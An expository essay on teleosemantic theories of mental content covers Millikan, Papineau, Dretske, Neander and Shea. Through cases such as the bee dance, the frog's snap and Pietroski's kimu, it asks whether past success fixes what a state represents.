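# Teleosemantics: whether past success fixes content, and whether success and correct content can come apart

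## What a theory of mental content has to explain

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about how thoughts, perceptions and other inner states come to be about things. According to these theories, what a state represents depends on what the state is for. In most versions, what it is for depends on what similar states did successfully in the past. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, credits the first full formulation to a 1984 book by the philosopher Ruth Millikan and calls the approach the most actively developed in its field. David Papineau, Fred Dretske and Karen Neander developed other versions. Tyler Burge objects that doing well and representing accurately are different, so one cannot explain the other.

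### A fox taken for a dog

A woman out walking at dusk sees a fox, takes it for a dog and calls to it. Her brain produces a pattern of neural firing that usually occurs when she sees a dog. That pattern is the *vehicle* of a representation, the physical item that has causes and effects, and a neuroscientist could record it without knowing what it was about. Its *content* is what it represents, here that there is a dog over there. The easiest way to specify the content is to state the condition under which the state would be accurate, which in her case is that there is a dog over there. *Accuracy* is the match between a state's content and how things are. There is only a fox, so her state is a *misrepresentation*. The content of a desire or motor command is instead the condition under which it would be satisfied, since nobody calls a desire for chocolate inaccurate.

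Misrepresentation is the puzzling part, as Shea (2018) illustrates in *Representation in Cognitive Science* with the example of a rat. Cells in the rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, fire in a pattern that represents where the rat is. If the pattern misrepresents the rat's position, the rat sets off the wrong way and misses its food. But whether the pattern is correct depends on where the rat actually is, and that seems to make no difference to how one group of cells activates another. Yet psychologists routinely use accurate representation to explain why an action succeeded and misrepresentation to explain why one failed, as when a man misses his train because he thought the time was earlier than it was.

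That practice already loosely ties accuracy to success. The walker's mistake does her no harm, and she may even get a good look at a fox because of it.

Most philosophers in this debate hold that any theory of content must allow for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains why, using the example of a belief that today is sunny. A state can only be that belief if it is true on sunny days and false on others. If it could not be false, it would not represent anything in particular.

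A theory of content must also explain content without presupposing it. A written word such as "dog" plausibly gets its meaning from the thoughts of the people who use it. As Shea points out, thoughts cannot all get their meaning in the same way, because each would need further thoughts to supply its meaning, and so on without end. Some states must therefore have content that they do not borrow from anything else with content. Saying that the walker's state means *dog* because it is about dogs does not explain its content, since "about" and "means" are two words for what needs explaining. Philosophers usually try to explain content in non-mental terms that do not mention meaning, such as causes, probabilities or evolutionary history. Such an account may not exist, but Shea thinks the only fair way to find out is to try to build one and see how well it does.

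### Why correlation is not enough

An obvious starting point is correlation. In one ordinary sense, smoke means fire because the two go together. Perhaps a pattern of neural firing means *dog* in the same way, because it goes with dogs.

The problem with meaning of this kind is that it cannot be false. If the smoke in a forest means fire, there is a fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts the spots on a patient's skin, which mean measles only if she has measles, with the sentence "Colleen currently has measles", which means the same thing whether or not Colleen is ill. Thoughts are like the sentence in that they can keep their meaning when they are false.

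A looser notion of correlation, on which a state carries information about whatever it makes more probable, avoids that difficulty, but it lets a state carry information about too many things. The walker's state makes it more probable that there is a dog nearby, but also that there is a mammal nearby, that there is something brown and furry, that light has fallen on her retina in a certain pattern, and that various other parts of her brain are active. Choosing the strongest of these correlations does not help, because according to Shea, a neural state usually correlates most strongly with other neural states. An animal may also do well to rely on quite a weak correlation, if the best warning it can get is a state that makes a predator only slightly more probable.

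The problem is clearest in cases of error. Dogs set off the walker's state, but so do foxes at odd angles and perhaps shaggy sheep in poor light. If the content of a state is whatever sets it off, then the content of hers is *dog, or fox at an odd angle, or shaggy sheep in poor light* rather than just *dog*, and she was right after all. Any other apparent mistake would also count as correct, because whatever triggers the state becomes part of its content. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, after the string of "or"s, and the name goes back to Jerry Fodor.

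It is hard to use probability to determine whether a mental state means *dog* or *dog or fox*. Suppose that dogs cause 90 of every 100 occurrences of the state and foxes cause the other 10. If the content is whatever is most probable given the state, then it is *dog or fox*, which has a probability of 1, while *dog* has a probability of only 0.9. A disjunction is always at least as probable as each of its parts, since wherever there is a dog there is a dog or a fox.

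An alternative is to reverse the probability, so that a state's content is whatever makes the state most probable. Suppose a dog in front of the walker triggers the state 80 per cent of the time and a fox 5 per cent. The content is then *dog* rather than *dog or fox*, because the probability for *dog or fox* must lie between those two figures. But dogs affect her brain only through a pattern of light on the retina. Some of the dogs that failed to trigger the state were in shadow and never produced the pattern, so when the pattern is present, the state follows more than 80 per cent of the time. The pattern therefore makes the state more probable than a dog does, which implies that the walker's state represents the pattern on her own retina instead of the dog.

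Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call this second difficulty the distality problem, and they tested whether theories built only from causes and probabilities can solve both it and the disjunction problem. Of the eight theories and 240 hybrids they considered, some could handle disjunction and some could handle distality, but none could handle both. They see some promise in one response, so they do not treat the result as the end of the approach. The result does suggest that a theory of content needs something besides causes and probabilities.

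One proposal is that only the causes that operate in normal conditions count towards content. In good light and at a sensible distance the walker would not confuse a fox with a dog, so this rules out the fox, but it does not rule out the retinal pattern, which is there in good light too. We also need to say what makes conditions normal. Martínez gives the example of tree rings, which match a tree's age only if the climate was favourable. After a few severe droughts, a tree has fewer rings than years. The onlooker decides which climate to treat as normal for the tree. If a neuroscientist decides which conditions are normal for the walker's brain, we get an account of what her state represents to the neuroscientist, when we wanted to know what it represents for her. And if "normal" just means "such that the state is accurate", the explanation uses the notion it was supposed to explain.

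The theorist needs a standard for how things are supposed to go that neither depends on what anyone thinks about it nor presupposes meaning, and biology appears to have one.

### What a heart is for

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Both effects are useful, the noise because doctors listen to it, but nearly everyone would say that only pumping is the heart's function. There are three well-known accounts of this difference.

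On the *etiological* account, also called the selected-effects account, a function is an effect that explains why the thing is there. Larry Wright proposed the general formula in the 1970s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) states it like this: the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. In Neander's version, the explanation is natural selection. The hearts of an animal's ancestors pumped blood, which helped the ancestors survive and reproduce, so selection favoured the genes for hearts. Those hearts also thumped, but the thumping did not help bring about today's hearts. Some theorists count only recent selection, to avoid saying that a penguin's flippers are for flying. Papineau and Dretske allow functions to come from learning as well as from evolution.

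The *propensity* account bases functions on the present and the likely future instead. For Bigelow and Pargetter (1987), in *Functions*, a trait has a function when it gives the creature a better chance of survival in its natural habitat, whatever the trait's history. They imagine a world exactly like this one that came into existence by chance five minutes ago. On the etiological account, none of the hearts in it has a function, which they find hard to believe. They also object that biologists like to explain a trait's survival by its function, and that this explains very little if, as the etiological account holds, having a function consists in having contributed to survival.

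Now that doctors use stethoscopes, the sound of the heart improves people's chances of survival, so Bigelow and Pargetter's propensity account appears to give it the function of alerting doctors. They admit that this seems wrong. They reply that the sound is an unavoidable by-product of pumping and would be there whether or not it helped anyone, and that the account could perhaps rule out such automatic contributions. They do not claim to have settled the matter.

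Robert Cummins's *causal-role* account, from 1975, explains how a complicated system manages to do something, rather than why its parts exist. Pumping is the heart's function in the circulatory system because the heart's ability to pump helps explain how the system can carry oxygen and waste around the body. Conley (2023), in *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction*, gives the full definition. An item functions as a pump in a system, relative to an analysis of what the system can do, when the item can pump in that system and the analysis correctly explains the system's capacity partly by that ability. The definition doesn't refer to history or survival, so it applies to the pistons of a car as well as to hearts. This also makes it very permissive, since one can analyse how a part of the body contributes to a disease, and that contribution will count as the part's function in that analysis.

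### Hearts that cannot pump

On the etiological account, a heart too diseased to pump at all still has the function of pumping, because the disease does not alter the history of hearts. The heart therefore has a function it cannot perform, which is what *malfunction* usually means.

By contrast, Cummins's definition gives a heart the function of pumping only if it can pump. This heart cannot, so it has no such function to fail at. Cummins accepts this consequence and denies that an account of function has to allow for malfunction.

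The propensity account allows for functions that are never exercised. Most bees never sting anything, but their stings are still for stinging. On this account, a healthy kidney also keeps its function when other organs have failed, because it would help if the rest of the body were healthy. But a heart that cannot pump does not improve its owner's chance of survival, and Conley counts this account, like Cummins's, among those that nearly everyone agrees do not allow for malfunction.

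Conley thinks the near-universal agreement is mistaken, because whether a heart is capable of pumping depends on the circumstances. A failing heart may be unable to pump efficiently in ordinary life but able to do so with medication or surgery, so it lacks one capacity and has another. On this view, the heart keeps its function because it can still pump efficiently under some conditions, and it is dysfunctional because those conditions are special. The proposal works best for hearts that treatment can restore. If it is right, the etiological account loses one of its main advantages, though it would still explain why hearts exist.

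Paul Davies argues that the etiological account cannot explain malfunction either. If an organ is a heart because of its function, he says, then an organ that cannot pump is not a heart, and so not a malfunctioning one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply by Ema Sullivan-Bissett, who adds a condition about structure to what makes an organ a heart, so that a diseased one still qualifies. Davies and Arno Wouters also doubt that biologists need the notion of malfunction. Sullivan-Bissett answers that philosophers trying to explain the mind may need it even if biologists do not. That seems fair, but it means that the need for the notion comes at least partly from the theory of content and not from biology alone.

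The walker's case shows the appeal for a theory of content. Suppose that states like hers persisted, in her or in her ancestors, because of what they did when dogs were about, and that foxes at dusk also set them off but don't help explain why she has them. Then her state means *dog*, not *dog or fox*, and this evening it has failed to do what it is there to do. This account of her state's function doesn't rely on the notions of belief, meaning or accuracy. The standard is also purely descriptive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of these theories can agree that a function alone, like a statistical norm, implies nothing about what anyone ought to do.

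However, misrepresentation can occur without malfunction. The walker's eyes and brain may be working perfectly, and the bad light may be the only cause of the error. The diseased heart matters to the theorist because it shows the gap between what a thing is for and what it does on a given occasion. The rival accounts also leave some gap of this kind, since a capacity can go unexercised, so it is not obvious that explaining the gap requires a history.

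The etiological story about the walker also depends heavily on the claim that such states persisted because of what they did. Presumably what they did was useful, such as helping someone avoid a bite or find a companion. Does that past success fix what a state represents, and does it do so finely enough to make the content *dog* rather than *furry animal* or *thing that may bite*? And can there be success without correct content, or correct content without success, not just for one walker on one evening but for a whole kind of state, throughout the history that is supposed to have given it its content?

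## How past success is said to fix content

Millikan, Papineau, Dretske and Neander each propose a rule for deriving a state's content from its history. They agree that the history matters because something in it worked, but disagree about which part of it determines the content. Millikan and Papineau look mainly at what the state led the animal to do, while Dretske and Neander look at what caused the state.

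### Millikan and the honeybee's dance

A honeybee that has found nectar goes back to the hive and dances on the comb. She runs in a straight line, waggling her body, then circles round and repeats the run. Other bees follow her movements and then fly out to feed. On an upright comb, she runs straight up when the nectar is in the direction of the sun, and 30 degrees to the right of vertical when it is 30 degrees to the right of the sun. The more distant the nectar, the longer each run lasts. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose each tenth of a second of waggling corresponds to 100 metres.

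Millikan calls the dancer the *producer* of a representation and the bees that act on it the *consumers*. Selection has fitted the two to each other, and in other cases learning can do the same. A producer and a consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as a visual system and the motor system it guides. (Shea builds his own theory without this division, because some representational systems are too interconnected to split so neatly.)

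To work out what a dance represents, Millikan starts with the purpose of the consumers' response. The bees that follow a dance fly out to fetch nectar, and they exist today because their ancestors fetched nectar that way. She then asks how past flights succeeded in bringing nectar back, and calls the answer the *Normal explanation*. The capital N marks a technical sense, since the explanation concerns the occasions that mattered for selection, which need not be typical.

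A bee danced a run with a certain angle and length, and her followers flew off at an angle and for a distance that depended on the run. They found nectar there and brought some home. The bees' nervous systems explain the flight, but finding nectar at the end of it depends on a match between the run and a place outside the hive. On this account, roughly, that match gives the dance its content, so a run straight up lasting 0.4 seconds represents nectar 400 metres towards the sun.

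The match has to be systematic. If the dancer turns her run by 30 degrees, the place it represents swings 30 degrees around the hive, and if she waggles for twice as long, the place is twice as far away. Millikan calls this a mapping rule. It assigns content to every signal in a set, including a dance whose exact angle and length may never have been danced before. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, compares such a dance to a chameleon's skin turning a shade of brown it has never been before. The new shade still has the function of matching the branch, because selection favoured a system that matches skin to background, whatever the background is.

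The dance's content isn't just *something that helps the hive is out there*, even though selection kept the dance because it benefited the hive. That condition would be the same for every dance, so it can't explain why bees that flew 400 metres towards the sun found nectar when bees that flew the other way would have found none. It also can't explain how the flights helped the hive, because saying that the bees reached something helpful only repeats that the flights helped.

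The two candidate contents also differ on whether particular dances are accurate. Suppose a farmer mows the clover after the dancer has left it, and the bees that follow the dance find a flowering hedge by chance along the way. The hive benefits, so the dance would be accurate if its content were *something that helps the hive is out there*. On Millikan's theory it is inaccurate, because there is no nectar 400 metres towards the sun. The bees found nectar, but not in the way that dances led their ancestors to it.

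For this to work, dances only need to have matched the nectar's location often enough for the followers to benefit, which doesn't require them to be reliable.

The method risks including too much in the content. Past flights also needed oxygen and gravity, but nobody thinks the dance represents gravity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several interpreters answer on Millikan's behalf that only conditions specific to the signal count, and gravity is present whether or not a bee dances. Poison is a harder case. Past success also required that the nectar not be poisoned, so perhaps the dance represents *nectar that is not poisoned*, and also rules out everything else that could have gone wrong. Neander pressed an objection of this kind. Millikan replies that the producer would need the function of making signals that match such a detailed condition, and that it lacks this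 function because it isn't sensitive to evidence of poison. Martínez has disputed this reply. Even if it works, the consumers' needs no longer determine the content by themselves. Millikan says she never meant them to, though many readers took her early work that way.

### Papineau and success semantics

Papineau originally designed his theory for creatures with beliefs and desires. Suppose the woman who called to a fox did so because she wanted to stroke a dog. Her belief and her desire together made her call. For Papineau, the content of her belief is the condition under which calling would get her what she wanted, which is roughly that there is a dog over there.

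The idea is older than teleosemantics. *Success semantics* (Nanay 2012) quotes Frank Ramsey's 1927 discussion of a chicken that avoids a kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. The chicken's behaviour is useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous, so Ramsey suggested that we might call the behaviour a belief that they are poisonous. He meant this to apply only to simple beliefs, not to those that people put into words. R. B. Braithwaite later connected belief in general with a readiness to act. In 1990 J. T. Whyte turned Ramsey's suggestion into a theory of all beliefs, now known as *success semantics*. On his theory, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that, when the belief and any given desire together cause an action, the action will fulfil that desire.

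Papineau accepts something close to this formula in a 1993 chapter, *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, but he thinks it is incomplete, because it explains what beliefs are about by taking for granted what desires are for. A man drinking from a bottle, for example, could be described as wanting water and believing that the bottle contains water, or as wanting gin and believing that it contains gin. The formula fits both descriptions, since in each case he gets what he wants if his belief is true. Adding that a desire is for whatever would result if the beliefs behind it were true doesn't help, because that is the same principle read in the other direction. Papineau compares using this one principle to explain both beliefs and desires to solving a single equation with two unknowns.

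He gets the second equation from selection. The ability to form desires like the man's exists because, in his ancestors' lives or earlier in his own, such desires led to a certain result. If the result was getting water into the body, then the desire is for water, and the belief that works with it is about water. For desires that people learn, the result is whatever rewarded them.

Whyte tried to fix the content of basic desires without any biology. He proposed that a desire is for whatever makes it go away, provided that this also encourages the person to act the same way next time. The proviso is needed because, as *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* points out, a glass of sour milk can end a desire for food without making anyone want to repeat the experience. Whyte himself noted that if someone slips cherries into your bag while you aren't looking, your desire to have cherries is fulfilled,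 but you learn nothing from it. He responded to this problem by asking what would happen if your perception were better. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that we can't tell what counts as better without already knowing what you want.

Papineau makes a different objection, that success doesn't always reinforce the means. He has often satisfied a desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop, but he has never come to want to go there for its own sake. Human beings can work out how to get things, so it would be odd if each success had to create a habit.

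Selection therefore seems a better foundation for desires than reinforcement alone, but it also has problems. Critics point to desires with no relevant history, like wanting to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree, and to desires that can't bring about their own satisfaction, like wanting sunny weather. Papineau can reply that people build such desires out of concepts that got their content elsewhere, as a new sentence gets its meaning from old words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this reply promising only if someone spells it out in detail.

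Beliefs pose a further problem because people rarely act on just one. If I go to the cupboard for cookies, I am relying on beliefs about the cupboard, the kitchen and the cookies, so no single belief, even if true, guarantees that I will get any. Papineau proposes working out the contents of all a person's beliefs together. I also rely on the belief about the cookies in many other actions, combined with different beliefs, and on his view its content is what it contributes to success across all of them.

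Even then, all my beliefs could be true and I could still fail because the cupboard is locked. Whyte said that people also act on a belief that nothing will get in the way, and that this belief would be false. Nanay finds this answer unsatisfactory on either of two readings. I can go to the cupboard without believing that nothing will stop me, as long as I don't believe it is locked. And if the extra belief is defined as whatever would guarantee success when added to the others, the theory is true by definition and explains nothing. He concludes that success can explain the content of the simple states that directly guide action, but not of beliefs in general. This narrower view is close to Ramsey's original suggestion, and it may be the safest form of success semantics.

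Papineau's later version doesn't need beliefs and desires. Suppose a state leads a consumer to behave in a certain way, and the consumer has the function of achieving a certain end. The state's content is then the condition that ensures the behaviour achieves that end. That end is the consumer's *specific function*, the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce. A desire for water has fulfilled its specific function once water is in the body, even if a diseased stomach can't use it. The state that guides the drinking is therefore about water, not survival. On either version, a state is in error when it occurs and its condition doesn't hold.

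### Dretske and the recruited indicator

In Dretske's terms, a state *indicates* a condition if, given suitable background circumstances, the state never occurs without that condition. Indication of this sort can't be mistaken. To allow for error, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, since things can fail to perform their functions.

In a 1988 book he explained how learning could supply such a function. Ramsey's chicken illustrates this. All the caterpillars with yellow stripes in its yard are poisonous, and one state of its brain occurs only when it sees one of them. So the state indicates poisonous caterpillars even before the chicken has eaten any, but it doesn't yet influence what the chicken does. After the chicken eats a few and falls ill, its brain changes so that the state makes it turn away.

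The state gained control of this movement because of what it indicated. If the state had occurred with harmless caterpillars instead, the chicken wouldn't have fallen ill, and the connection wouldn't have formed. Dretske calls this *recruiting* an indicator to cause a movement, and he holds that the state thereby acquires the function of indicating what it was recruited for indicating. Agustín Vicente later used this idea against Burge. If a harmless striped caterpillar now enters the yard and the chicken turns away, the chicken's state is in error.

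However, the state also indicated stripes, and if its content is only that there is something striped, the chicken has made no mistake. Dretske had already raised this difficulty in 1986 with a simpler organism. Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that align with the earth's magnetic field and so steer them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up towards the surface and die. This counts as misrepresentation if we describe the magnets' function as indicating the oxygen-free sediment, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly.

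Dretske's solution was to require that an organism be able to keep learning new ways to recognise the same thing. The chicken might learn to recognise poisonous caterpillars by their smell, then by the way they crawl, with no fixed limit on the number of methods. There is then no fixed list of stimuli that its state has the function of indicating, and the only constant is the poisonous caterpillar. The bacteria can't learn a second method, so their magnets don't clearly represent anything.

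Philosophers still disagree about whether such learning would solve the problem. It also seems wrong to say that an animal can misperceive only what it has learned to perceive, since many senses work from birth. By 1988 Dretske appears to have given up the general requirement, though he still held that a state's content can explain behaviour only after learning. That leaves no clear account of the content of innate perception.

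### Neander and what a sensory system responds to

Neander also looks to the causes of a state, but she bases content on the functions that natural selection gave the senses. In her view, a sensory system can have the function of *responding* to something, which means that the thing causes the system to change in a particular way. Suppose selection favoured visual systems that went into a certain state when something red was in view. The state then represents that something red is there. If an illusion puts a person into the same state when nothing red is present, the state misrepresents what is there.

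A red object affects the visual system only by way of light, so the system responds to both. The distality problem is to explain why the system's state represents the object rather than the light. Neander answers that selection favoured systems that responded to the light because they thereby responded to the object, and not the other way round.

Price and Artiga have questioned whether that solution is consistent with the rest of Neander's theory. Schulte thinks it is, but that it gives the wrong contents in some cases, probably including smell. Neander also requires that a property be able to cause the states that represent it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ganson objects that we see how far away things are partly by using cues that correlate with distance but aren't caused by it. Tomorrow can't cause anybody to think about tomorrow, either. That doesn't count against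 Neander, who offers her theory only for sensory perception, but how other thoughts get their content still needs explaining.

### What the frog's eye represents

A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. This usually gets it food in its natural surroundings, but it will also snap at a passing speck of dirt. A state of its visual system triggers the snap, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether that state represents a fly, food or just something small, dark and moving. Whether the frog is wrong when it snaps at dirt depends on which of these the state represents.

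| Theory | What the frog's state represents | Does a speck of dirt make it inaccurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food at this place and time | Yes |
| Papineau | A flying insect in that direction | Yes |
| Dretske | Nothing definite, if the frog has only one way of detecting prey | No definite answer |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |

Fodor used the frog to argue that selection can't settle what a detector represents. If every fly in a pond is a small, dark, moving thing and every small, dark, moving thing there is a fly, then frogs that are good at catching one are equally good at catching the other. We can then apparently describe the detector's function either way. But if the content depends on which description we choose, it doesn't come from biology.

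Neander showed that a related difficulty remains for actual frogs, whose ponds contain specks of dirt as well as prey. She asks us to imagine antelopes whose altered haemoglobin takes up more oxygen. This lets them climb to richer summer pasture, so they stay healthier and leave more offspring. Selection favoured the altered haemoglobin because of this whole series of effects. It likewise favoured the frog's detector because the detector responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them, and eating them kept it alive. Both the look of the prey and its food value are part of the detector's selection history, even if they don't always go together.

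Teleosemantic theorists therefore have to specify which link in the series determines the state's content. For Millikan, the consumer of the state is the system that makes the frog snap, and its function is to provide food. Past snaps provided food because food was there. They didn't nourish the frog because the target was dark, and its being a fly mattered only because flies are food.

Papineau also goes by what makes the snap successful, but he stops earlier in the series. He once thought that the frog's state had no determinate content, because nothing singled out catching an insect, filling the stomach or getting nutrients into the blood as the result that mattered. If frogs had desires, we could use those to choose among the results. But damage to different parts of a frog's visual system can separately disrupt its catching of prey, its avoidance of obstacles and its escape from looming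 threats, which suggests that a frog has several independent control systems and no central place where beliefs serve desires. Papineau now relies on Neander's notion of specific functions. If a frog catches an insect but can't swallow it, its prey-catching system need not be faulty. That system's specific function is to catch flying insects, and the visual state is part of the system, so the state represents a flying insect.

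This seems to rule out *stomach filler* and *source of nutrients*. It is less clear that it rules out *frog food*, because a frog that catches a flying insect catches frog food with the same snap. We can use specific functions to decide where in the series to stop, but not how to describe what we find there.

Dretske's theory gives the least definite answer. If the frog has only one way of detecting its prey and can't learn others, it is in the same position as the magnetic bacteria. His later emphasis on learning doesn't help much either, to the extent that frogs snap by instinct.

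Neander holds that selection can only have favoured a sensitivity that ancestral frogs had. Their eyes reacted to size, darkness and movement but not to the nourishment inside a fly, so the visual system can't have the function of responding to nourishment. On her view, a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, misrepresents when it tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs. But a healthy frog that snaps at a speck of dirt correctly represents it as small, dark and moving.

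Papineau thinks Neander wrongly assumes that nothing in a healthy animal can malfunction just because its surroundings are unhelpful. Millikan objects that limiting content to what a sense organ can detect leaves out too much. She asks how a tortoise could then ever think that there is food over there, since being nutritious is an invisible property.

Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan and Papineau with an example about imaginary creatures called kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause and that they like being in. These kimu climb a hill each morning to look at the red sunrise. The snorf, which eat kimu, hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutants survive and the mutation spreads. Pietroski thinks it obvious that the new state represents red. If somebody planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would walk happily towards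 it. But seeing red has helped the kimu only by leading them away from the snorf, so on Millikan's theory the state represents that there are no snorf in a certain direction. Yet a modern kimu might never have met a snorf and might not recognise one.

Millikan accepts this result. Price defends it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see something red. Papineau suggests that we are reading too much into the story. If the kimu had a visual system like ours, which they could also use to find apples or avoid blood, the state would have to suit all those purposes and might well represent red. But if the state has only ever moved them away from snorf, it is less strange to say that it represents safety from snorf. I can't tell from the story which of these cases holds, since it leaves out what else the kimu use their eyes for.

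Much of the disagreement is about what contents should explain. Neander wants them to explain how a visual system works. Vision scientists generally hold that the brain represents an object's surface features, such as its size and movement, before it represents anything deeper. The content *small, dark and moving* fits that view, but *frog food* doesn't. Papineau wants contents to explain why behaviour succeeds. A fisherman who believes that there are lobsters in a bay sets his traps there, and he catches some because the belief is true. Similarly, the frog gets fed when there is an insect in front of it. If its state represented only something small, dark and moving, the frog could go hungry even when the state was accurate.

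Others have offered compromises. Nicholas Agar combines the answers into *small, dark, moving frog food*, while Martínez argues for something like *fly*, because being a fly explains why the look and the nourishment so often go together. Bergman thinks the content is slightly indeterminate, much as "tall" is vague, and that this indeterminacy needn't carry over to human beliefs.

Past success narrows down what a state represents, but it doesn't pick out a single content until we add a rule about which part of the success counts. The choice of rule also affects how closely accuracy follows success. Under Neander's rule, a healthy frog in a pond full of floating dirt could consistently represent its targets accurately without catching any food.

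### Failing at what worked before

Because all four theories make a state's content depend on what happened earlier, they allow the state to fail today. Mowing a field doesn't change the past flights that gave the bees' dance its content, so the dance still represents nectar in the field and is wrong, though the dancer may be healthy. In other cases the signal itself, like the diseased heart, can't perform its function. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, attributes this to the producing device having worked under abnormal conditions. A sick bee, for example, might dance so erratically that no other bee could follow her.

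Nor is there any limit on how many failures can happen at once. If farmers mowed every field before the bees reached it, every dance this summer could be inaccurate without losing its content. (If that went on for many generations, theorists who count only recent selection might say that the dance had lost its function.)

But these theories require some accuracy in the past. If bee dances had never matched the location of nectar, the match couldn't explain how the bees' ancestors fed themselves, and Millikan would have no grounds for saying that dances represent nectar. Papineau needs past occasions on which the right condition made the behaviour succeed, Dretske needs a state that indicated something when the animal recruited it, and Neander needs ancestors that responded to the thing represented. These theories can therefore accept any number of errors now, but they have much more difficulty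 with a state that has been useful throughout its history without ever being accurate.

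## Success through learning, and whether content needs a history

Natural selection fitted the bee's dance to nectar and the frog's snap to flies over many generations, so a theory that derives content from ancestors' successes has a long record of success to draw on in those cases. But animals acquire most of the states that psychologists study through learning. None of your ancestors had a brain state for recognising your dentist, so the theory can't explain what yours represents by what such a state did for them.

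Millikan derives the functions of some learned states from the function of the mechanism that does the learning. Shea illustrates this with a baby, Zeb, who learns to recognise his father, Abe. Human babies prefer looking at faces, and the mechanism that learns faces plausibly evolved for keeping track of individual people. Which people it should track depends on whom the baby meets. Zeb's new state therefore has the function of tracking Abe, even though there was no natural selection for tracking Abe in particular.

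This works because learning faces is a fairly specific job. But much human learning comes from mechanisms that detect patterns of any kind. Suppose you hear a loon, a diving bird, often enough that your brain can complete its song from the first few notes. Your new state could represent loons in general, this particular loon or just a pattern of sound. The mechanism evolved to find useful patterns in sensory input, and it has done that whichever of the three your state represents.

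If you act on the new state and the results make you more likely to act that way again, your own past contains successes that could give the state a more specific function. Dretske's recruited indicators get their functions this way, and Millikan and Papineau also allow that some learning is a kind of selection in its own right. But Dretske's account covers only learning in which a reward strengthens an action. Shea wanted a theory that covers more kinds of learning and still applies to the products of evolution.

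### Outcomes that a system reliably brings about

Shea's theory is about fairly simple states, like those that guide your arm when you reach for a cup. He sets aside conscious states, beliefs and desires. He first asks which of a system's many effects could count as tasks it performs.

One requirement is that the effect be *robust*, meaning that the system must produce it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances that could affect whether it succeeds. For example, if experimenters secretly move a target while a person's eyes are jumping as she reaches for it, her arm corrects its course and her finger still lands on the target. If she puts on goggles that shift everything she sees 15 degrees to one side, she misses at first by nearly that much, but after a series of attempts she hits the target again. When she takes the goggles off, she misses in the opposite direction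 until she readjusts.

A ball that kept shaking itself would reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but this outcome isn't robust in Shea's sense, because the ball shakes the same way whatever happens to it. A system doesn't need several methods to produce a robust outcome, though. A plant that scatters its seeds in all directions can qualify if it uses various cues to the season to time the scattering. Robust outcomes don't always involve representations, and Shea doesn't define them in terms of goals that the system represents, because he wants to use them to explain representation.

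An outcome can be robust without being a success. A guided missile that misrepresents its own position might land a kilometre north of its target every time. Shea therefore adds a requirement about how the system came to produce the outcome.

Shea starts from Wright's formula, on which a thing's function is an effect that explains why the thing is there. The formula is too broad for his purposes. If a gas hose leaks and the gas poisons everyone who comes to fix it, the leak persists because of what it does, but nobody would explain the hose's behaviour by what it represents. He replaces the formula with three processes that can *stabilise* an outcome, meaning that past occurrences of the outcome help explain why the system produces it now.

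These processes are natural selection, learning from feedback, and the survival of an individual organism. For example, an *E. coli* bacterium swims in a straight line until it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. Tumbling has kept that bacterium away from poison in the past, which is partly why it is still alive to tumble today.

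The contribution also has to be direct and systematic. When a macaque reaches for a grape and eats it, moving its arm and getting the grape both help keep it alive, but only getting the grape does so directly. A single lucky accident isn't systematic if there is no general reason why the behaviour should have helped.

Shea calls an outcome a *task function* if it is both robust and stabilised in one of these ways. He also counts robust outcomes that someone designed a system to produce, but he sets these aside when explaining where content first comes from, because designers' intentions already have content. Often all three processes stabilise the same outcome. For example, natural selection equipped mountain chickadees to retrieve food they have hidden, and a bird that does so has also learned from finding food in the past and would probably have starved without it.

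The processes can also conflict. A rat can learn to press a lever that electrically stimulates its brain's reward centres. This learning gives the rat a task function, even though pressing the lever doesn't help it survive or reproduce.

Shea combines robustness with stabilisation because he thinks they belong to a cluster of features that makes it informative to describe a system as representing things. Selection and learning tend to make useful outcomes more robust, because an animal does better if it can get food in more situations and by more routes. One good way to achieve this is to have internal states that track relevant things in the world, so these features tend to occur together in nature.

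### From a task to a content

A task function gives us something to explain, but it isn't enough to determine what any internal state represents. To work that out, Shea looks at how the system performed the task. If its states helped because they correlated with something in the environment, they represent that thing.

Correlation here means only that one state changes the probability of another, but the correlation must also hold for the same reason in new cases as in old ones. Suppose meat of a certain shade of green makes people ill because of bacteria, and leaves of the same shade happen to contain a toxin. Someone who got ill from the meat and then avoided the leaves would be right, but only by luck, because the correlation she learned about doesn't explain her success with the leaves.

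A state still correlates with many things, so Shea selects the correlation that explains the success without relying on a further correlation. The state in the frog's eye correlates with little black things, but this explains how the frog's ancestors got fed only if we add that little black things tend to be food. The state's correlation with nutritious flying objects explains their success directly. Shea's answer is therefore closer to Millikan's and Papineau's than to Neander's.

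Relations other than correlation can also be useful. The cells in the hippocampus that track a rat's position also fire when the rat is resting or about to set off, in sequences that correspond to possible routes, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. On the account Shea adopts, the rat compares these sequences and takes the route whose sequence finishes soonest, which is usually the shortest. This works because a relation between cells matches a relation between places. Shea calls this a *structural correspondence* and concludes that when one cell activates another, this represents that the corresponding places are close together.

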